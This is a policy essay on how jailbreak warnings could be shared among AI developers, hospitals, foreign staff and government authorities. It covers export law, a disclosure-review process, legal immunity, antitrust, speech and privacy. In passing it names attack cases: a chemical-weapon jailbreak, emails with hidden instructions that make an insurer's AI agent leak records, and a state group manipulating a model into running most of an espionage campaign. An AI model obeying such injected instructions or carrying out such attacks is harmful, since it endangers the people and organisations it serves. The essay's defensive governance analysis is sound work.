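The hospital is the easiest recipient to overlook. It doesn't need to know the jailbreak, because Alder can fix the model without its help. But its doctors ask about poisons every day, and a stricter filter might block an answer while a patient is waiting. Alder should notify the hospital, because Alder knows when the filter will change.

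Sharing bulletins with foreign staff is harder because US export rules apply to them even inside the country, so Alder's lawyers would have to check what the file contains. A disguised question probably wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, but a model's answer might. Hersman thinks it isn't realistic to spread sensitive information widely through companies that employ foreigners. That seems right for intelligence and weapons chemistry, but too strict for the way a question is disguised. If Alder's best classifier engineer is Canadian, excluding her could delay the patch by days, and she is no more likely to leak the prompts than an American colleague.

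The start-up might have weak security, and its model might be too limited to give dangerous help. Testing the model first avoids sending a working attack to a company that doesn't need it. If the start-up builds on Alder's model, Alder's patch will protect it, and the start-up needs only the email domain to look for the group among its users.

An open-weight developer needs the prompts to build and test a patched version. But people will keep using the old copies, so a leak would stay dangerous much longer than a leak about Alder's model. For the same reason, the authority should think carefully before publishing even a description of the technique after six months.

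Americans would benefit if Chinese developers fixed the jailbreak too, since the group can move to any model that still answers. But an authority should assume that the Chinese government will read whatever it sends. It's unclear whether the reporting rules that worried Microsoft cover jailbreaks, but a cautious official wouldn't count on jailbreaks being exempt. The authority could describe a defence without describing the disguise. For example, it could advise the developer to check its model's answers for instructions on making certain chemicals, which doesn't require knowing how the user asked. Export law might still forbid sharing some of the details, so the advice would have to be quite general.

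### Why an authority might stay silent

Sometimes an authority will send nothing. Even a carefully edited warning could reveal its source, or police might want to watch the group for another week and arrest its supplier. Hersman points out that laws against spreading weapons information apply to governments as well as companies, so an official may be unsure whether a warning is legal. CSET adds that the government might want to keep other countries unsure of what the most advanced models can do, at least for a while, though it warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad.

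An agency might also want to exploit the flaw. For software flaws, the US handles this dilemma through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Suppose the NSA discovers a flaw in a common email program. It could use the flaw to read a foreign general's messages, or it could tell the program's maker, which would protect millions of users but end the NSA's access. Under the VEP, several agencies weigh these interests together and either disclose the flaw or keep it and reconsider later. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* explains that American agencies had used flaws offensively since at least the 1990s but had no such joint process until 2010.

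The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has published very little about the results. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions. The other ten came from reconsidering cases from earlier years, which is a good argument for regular reviews.

The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the agencies kept secret, so the 39 they disclosed could be nearly all of those they reviewed or only a few. ODNI also doesn't know how many of the 39 the makers patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes loopholes that keep some flaws out of the review. When that article was published, the government had released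 figures for no other year, though it should have been doing so since 2018.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm if the secret gets out. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA hacking tools and offered them for auction in 2016. The Century Foundation describes two attacks that followed in 2017, one by ransomware that spread through Windows computers and disrupted British hospitals, and another, NotPetya, that began in Ukraine. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* nonetheless defends the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the government uses to decide whether to disclose flaws, as "a good process for a critical function". Both views are reasonable, since a review can reduce the number of flaws an agency keeps but can't prevent the rest from being stolen.

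There seems to be no detailed public proposal to extend the VEP to jailbreaks. The nearest discussion is a paper about software, summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). It examines the growing tension between attack and defence now that AI in both the United States and China can find software flaws, and calls for governments, software makers and emergency teams to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally. If AI helps both countries search faster, someone else is more likely to find a flaw that the NSA keeps secret, which weakens the case for keeping it secret.

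American agencies have little reason to keep most jailbreaks of American models secret. An agency that wants Claude to answer without its usual safeguards can ask Anthropic, and White House policy since June 2026 has been to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. Keeping a jailbreak of a Chinese model secret would be more tempting. The jailbreak might show what the model can do without its safeguards, and under the same policy the director of national intelligence must make collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies a priority. But if the same prompt also works on Claude, keeping it secret leaves Americans exposed to anyone else who finds it.

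A version of the VEP for AI could be simple. Agencies would have a few days to warn affected American developers about any jailbreak that helps with mass-casualty weapons, unless a senior official gave a written reason for waiting. Someone from CAISI could argue the developers' side, and the agencies would review each delay every month. They should also record whether the developers fixed the problem, since ODNI can't say whether its 39 software flaws were fixed.

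### Protecting the company that reported

A bulletin based on a company's incident report can expose that company's secrets. It might reveal what kind of question a model fails on, which customer was harmed, or what a classifier doesn't check. Attackers could exploit the weaknesses in the model and the classifier, and competitors could use all three facts to win customers.

Removing the company's name from a bulletin hides less than it would in a larger industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six frontier developers are working with the White House on its Accord on Super Intelligence. Suppose a regulator writes in a bulletin that one of the six has reported a jailbreak that works during voice calls, and that an attacker used it through a pharmacy chain's telephone assistant. If only three of the developers offer voice calls, readers can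 rule out the other three. They can identify both the developer and the customer if the pharmacy chain has advertised whose model it uses.

The authority could leave out the pharmacy, since other developers don't need to know about it, but it has to include the voice calls so that developers can test their own models. It could, however, try the jailbreak on all six models and base the bulletin on its own results. A bulletin saying that the jailbreak works on four of the six models tested would be more useful than an account of one company's incident, and it wouldn't reveal who reported the problem. The authority would need access to all six models and perhaps a day or two for the tests. If the jailbreak worked on only one model, the authority could tell that company privately and skip the bulletin.

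Hersman suggests pooling anonymised data from several companies inside her proposed center, which would also ease antitrust concerns. Pooling works well for common misuse such as fraud, where a hundred cases can hide any one company's identity, but in a rare weapons case the authority might wait months for a second report to combine with the first.

The reporting company could check a draft of the bulletin, since it knows best which details would identify it. It should have a few hours to object but no veto, because a veto would let it delay the warning until its own patch was ready. Some companies may decide that everyone will guess who they are anyway and agree to be named. Other developers could then phone them with questions.

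## Whether companies will trust a sender that can punish them

Leaving a company's name out of a bulletin hides its identity from rivals and attackers, but the authority that received the report still knows who sent it. That authority's government may also regulate the company, buy its products or prosecute its staff. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, discovers that its model helped someone plan a poisoning, and that one of its engineers had dismissed two earlier alarms. Other developers could learn most from the dismissed alarms, but those are what Alder's lawyers would most want to leave out of the report.

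### Do companies share more when nobody can sue them?

The Frontier Model Forum's concern that penalties and lawsuits discourage sharing is common in business. On 1 November 2026, 35 American business groups raised it in a letter to Congress about cyber threats. They wrote that AI now lets attackers exploit flaws at machine speed, and that defenders can keep up only if they have "legal certainty" (quoted in Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

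Business groups want to keep the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Critics of such protection worry that a company nobody can sue has less reason to be careful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the act at the time, partly because of its broad immunity and vague definitions.

Both sides have since had a rough test, because the Act expired on 30 September 2025 and Congress has alternated between lapses and short renewals ever since. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

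Daniel's members were already used to sharing, so they had the least reason to stop. Many AI developers would be new to sharing, and their lawyers would be asking these questions for the first time. But immunity doesn't guarantee sharing. Participation in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing collapsed after 2020, while the Act was fully in force. Legal protection probably helps persuade a company to join a channel, but whether it stays depends on the quality of the warnings.

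### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act protects two kinds of information: "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures", which are ways of stopping one. The U.S. Code sets out the main protections:

- Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving this information in the way the Act prescribes.
- Companies don't break antitrust law by exchanging it for cybersecurity purposes.
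- A company keeps its trade secrets and legal privilege in what it gives the government, and agencies must withhold the material from freedom-of-information requests.
- Federal, state and local authorities may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it can inform their cybersecurity rules.

The limit on regulators partly separates the people who send warnings from the people who enforce the law. But agencies may still use what a company reports to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute fraud, espionage or theft of trade secrets, so the company can't assume that prosecutors will never see it.

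The immunity is narrower than its critics feared. If Alder's careless safeguards let an attacker read a hospital's records, the hospital could still sue over the safeguards after Alder reported the attack to CISA. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the agency isn't allowed to release the report to a journalist or an injured patient.

A company that sends an indicator to the federal government generally gets immunity only if it uses Homeland Security's email, web form or automated system, or talks to its own federal regulator. A chief executive who mentions a jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary by phone, as Amazon's did in June 2026, probably doesn't qualify. Such a call could still be lawful, because the Act's permission to share applies even where its immunity doesn't, according to CISA guidance (2024).

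All this protection is temporary. In February 2026 Congress renewed the Act until 30 September and backdated the renewal to cover the lapse (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would add ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, has blocked a long renewal because of an argument about free speech.

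If the Act lapses again, companies keep their protection for what they shared before the end date. Anything they share during the lapse will be protected only if Congress backdates the next renewal too.

### Does the Act cover jailbreaks?

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) states that the Act covers information about AI only if it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator can describe a method of defeating a "security control", which must protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. A jailbreak may defeat a classifier that stops a model from explaining nerve agents, but that classifier protects people, and it would be hard to argue that it also protects a computer system or its information.

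The definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service. The Act therefore probably covers only some AI warnings.

| Subject of the warning | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An email with hidden instructions that makes an insurer's AI agent reveal customer records | Yes | The attack exposes confidential information on a computer system |
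| A jailbreak that gets a model to break into other organisations' networks | Probably | The jailbreak leads to attacks on computer systems |
| Fake accounts that distil a model | Arguable | Distillation may harm confidentiality, or may only break the terms of service |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon | Probably not | The danger is to people rather than to a computer system |
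| A romance scammer who has a model write love letters | Almost certainly not | The scammer attacks a person and breaks the terms of service |

The case in the second row has already happened. CNAS (2026) recounts how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's model into carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. A company could share details of that case with some confidence. It would have much less protection if it shared details of a chemical weapons jailbreak, which could kill far more people.

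Daniel thinks he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he would "absolutely" add distillation. CISA's fact sheet puts AI safety topics, including risks to human life, outside the playbook's scope, but its reporting checklist includes the adversarial prompt and the answer that shows it worked. An engineer could complete the checklist for a toxin jailbreak and only later learn that the Act didn't protect the report.

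CISA's ANCHOR-CI council is meant to let companies and officials discuss threats to critical infrastructure, as an earlier partnership council did until Homeland Security closed it in 2025. Critics see a gap in the legal protection for companies that take part. The 2015 Act can fill only part of that gap, because it covers indicators and defensive measures, and much of a useful conversation is neither. For example, an engineer who admits that the team knew about a weakness in March but had nobody free to fix it helps the other participants learn but puts the company at risk.

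### What happens to a company that ignores a bulletin?

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), the Act creates no duty to act on an indicator or to warn anyone else about it, but other law might. A company can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against harm it could foresee, and a bulletin makes harm much easier to foresee.

Suppose the April bulletin reaches Alder, nobody opens it for three weeks, and the group then uses Alder's model to poison twenty people. The victims' lawyers would ask when the bulletin arrived. Immunity for receiving an indicator would hardly help Alder, because the victims would be suing over its failure to act on the warning. They would still have to prove that a patch would have prevented the poisoning, which is difficult if a rival's model would have answered the same questions. No American court seems to have decided such a case.

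Refusing bulletins may not be the safer legal choice, though a cautious lawyer might recommend it. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges sailed into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed official weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs responsible, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A developer that turns down free warnings could face a similar argument.

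Acting on a bulletin also carries some risk. *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), from the US law firm WilmerHale, states that the Act gives immunity for monitoring computer systems but not for operating defensive measures. If Alder's hurried classifier blocks a hospital's poisons unit while a patient is waiting, the hospital can sue.

A legislature could reduce both risks by telling courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if it tested the warning within a few days, recorded the results and gave its reasons for any decision not to patch. The presumption would reward companies for taking these steps, and the records would give the authority the replies it needs.

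### Can competitors exchange warnings legally?

In April 2014, the U.S. Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explained in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical and very different from companies' prices or business plans. The statement is only guidance, so it can't stop a private lawsuit. The exemption in the 2015 Act can stop one, but under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, it doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

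Warnings about AI can come close to those limits. Suppose Alder tells five rivals that it has banned a life sciences platform, and all five ban the platform too. The bans would be sensible if the platform serves a weapons programme, but its owner could call them a boycott. A shared file of suspicious accounts also looks a little like a customer list. A bulletin from an authority is safer, because each company hears about the platform from the government and makes its own decision.

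*AI Integrity* (2026) argues that existing antitrust protections may not cover sharing information about attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from. It recommends that Homeland Security establish an explicit safe harbour for developers who share this information. The department could explain how it interprets the 2015 Act, but only Congress could create an exemption.

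Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies even if their fears have little legal basis. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, but that year the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

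The fears have grown since. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

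An agreement to slow down would give customers fewer or later products, which is a traditional concern of antitrust law, whereas sharing jailbreaks lets every company improve its product. A court should be able to tell these apart, but the same conversation may include both. If six developers discuss a severe jailbreak that none of them can fix, somebody will probably suggest that they all delay their next release.

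In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A broad exemption could protect exchanges of jailbreaks, but also joint decisions about release dates, which could hurt customers more. The Chamber also signed the letter asking Congress to renew the 2015 Act, but that Act's exemption is much narrower, covering only cyber threats and help in dealing with them.

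### When a warning about content becomes pressure

Some bulletins would concern what models say. An official might warn developers that foreign agents are using chatbots to write false stories about an election, and suggest that the models refuse certain requests. The First Amendment allows American officials to try to persuade a company to suppress speech, but forbids them to coerce it.

The Supreme Court heard a case about this difference, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), but did not decide how much pressure an official may apply. Two states and five social media users had sued over officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue, largely because they couldn't show that officials had caused the restrictions on their posts. The platforms had their own policies and often used their own judgement.

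The Court had given more useful guidance four weeks earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The gun group alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously ruled that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion. They considered Vullo's power over the insurer, what she had said, and how the insurer had understood it. New York's new AI office is part of the same department, so the office would be wise to keep deadlines and hints of penalties out of any bulletin about lawful content. A bulletin about a nerve agent jailbreak would raise few such problems.

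Officials who fear a lawsuit may stop sending warnings. In July 2023 the trial judge in the *Murthy* case restricted contacts between federal agencies and platforms. The order exempted national security and foreign interference in elections. Even so, Meta said in November 2023 that government sharing of information about foreign election interference had been paused since July. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed such information to platforms.

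Platforms stopped receiving warnings about foreign influence campaigns partly because of an argument over Covid posts. An authority could lower the risk of this happening with AI by keeping the staff who send bulletins on weapons and hacking separate from any who deal with political content.

The same argument is delaying renewal of the 2015 Act. Paul wants an amendment that would make it illegal for officials to threaten platforms over speech, and says he would then support a long renewal. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Paul's worry about pressure is reasonable, but the Act is an odd target because its definition of a threat already excludes protected speech.

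Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, so Paul will lose the committee chair in January. Peters is retiring, and Roll Call reported that it was uncertain who would lead the committee under the Democrats.

### Users' private conversations

A user's conversations with a model are often the best evidence of misuse, but they may be very personal. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, written with services such as email in mind, generally bars providers from voluntarily giving the contents of messages to anyone, or account records to the government. Providers may disclose either in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or to protect their own rights and property.

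How far this law applies to chatbots is unsettled. If it does apply, Alder could probably tell the police about a user who seems ready to poison someone, but would struggle to justify handing over the conversations of forty customers who merely share an email domain. For European users, Alder would also need a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

Privacy law causes fewer problems for information going the other way, from an authority to developers. The testing body can send Alder an email domain without learning anything about Alder's customers. But if officials ask Alder to search for a named person and report back, a court might treat Alder as the government's agent and ask whether the search needed a warrant. The 2015 Act does not authorize officials to demand information from a company, or to withhold indicators from one that sends nothing in return. Banks search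 their records for suspects under rules written for that purpose, and a similar law would give Hersman's proposed center a stronger legal basis.

### What other companies could learn from Anthropic's disputes

In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Four months later the Commerce Department issued its export order over a jailbreak, which had not been an issue in the Pentagon dispute.

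Just Security reports that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out because of the earlier dispute. This is hard to test because the government probably issued the order under its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, and it doesn't publish such letters or its reasons. Other developers can't tell whether the government acted because of a dangerous jailbreak or because Anthropic had annoyed the Pentagon. If the dispute was even part of the reason, a company on bad terms with the administration would be foolish to volunteer a weakness.

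Anthropic's behaviour is weak evidence either way, because it promised officials more information while they were deciding whether to lift the controls. Such pressure can make companies file reports without making them candid. A frightened company will report what officials are likely to discover anyway, and may avoid writing down the rest.

Officials also heard about the jailbreak from Amazon, which was describing another company's model. A company risks much less by reporting a competitor's weakness than its own. An authority that receives mostly reports about competitors should treat this as a sign that companies don't trust it.

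### Which protections would help most?

Hersman's firewall could restrain an ambitious regulator, but the White House has authority over officials on both sides of it. An agency's internal rule would therefore have offered little protection in June. Congress could strengthen the firewall by writing it into law and letting a company challenge any order that relied on protected information. The 2015 Act already calls for audits and sanctions against officials who knowingly break its rules.

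A neutral host, like NASA in aviation, offers stronger protection, because once it has destroyed the original report, later officials can't get the reporter's name by changing the rules. But anonymity would be hard to keep in such a small industry, and a host outside government may depend on funding that the government can withdraw. *AI Integrity* instead proposes an AI-ISAC that includes the developers, the NSA and the FBI. Warnings might travel faster that way, but few engineers would describe their own mistakes to a group that included the FBI.

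Limits on use are the easiest protection to add, because the 2015 Act already contains them. Daniel suggests renewing the Act unchanged for a few years while lawmakers update it for AI. They could extend it to jailbreaks that threaten people as well as computers. Lawmakers should protect the report without excusing the conduct behind it. If a regulator finds the two dismissed alarms through its own inspection, it should be free to punish Alder for them, even if Alder had also reported them. Similarly, American prosecutors can't use compelled testimony against the witness who gave it, but they can still prosecute that witness on independent evidence. Limits on use meet the critics' concern better than a general immunity would.

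None of these protections obliges the government to warn anyone. Under the 2015 Act, sharing an indicator with one company does not give other companies a right to it. Congress could add a duty to warn, modeled on the one American intelligence agencies already have. Since 2015, Intelligence Community Directive 191 has required them to warn the intended victim when they learn of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. They may stay silent for certain reasons, such as protecting a source, but they have to document the decision.

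An AI version could require an agency to warn a developer when it has credible evidence that people are using the developer's model to prepare a mass-casualty attack. A judge would rarely see enough secret evidence to enforce this duty, so the agencies should report to Congress how many warnings they sent and how many they withheld. The duty wouldn't protect Alder from punishment, but it would entitle Alder to warnings in return for its candour. Congress could add the duty to the next renewal of the 2015 Act, together with the wider limits on use, without creating a new agency.
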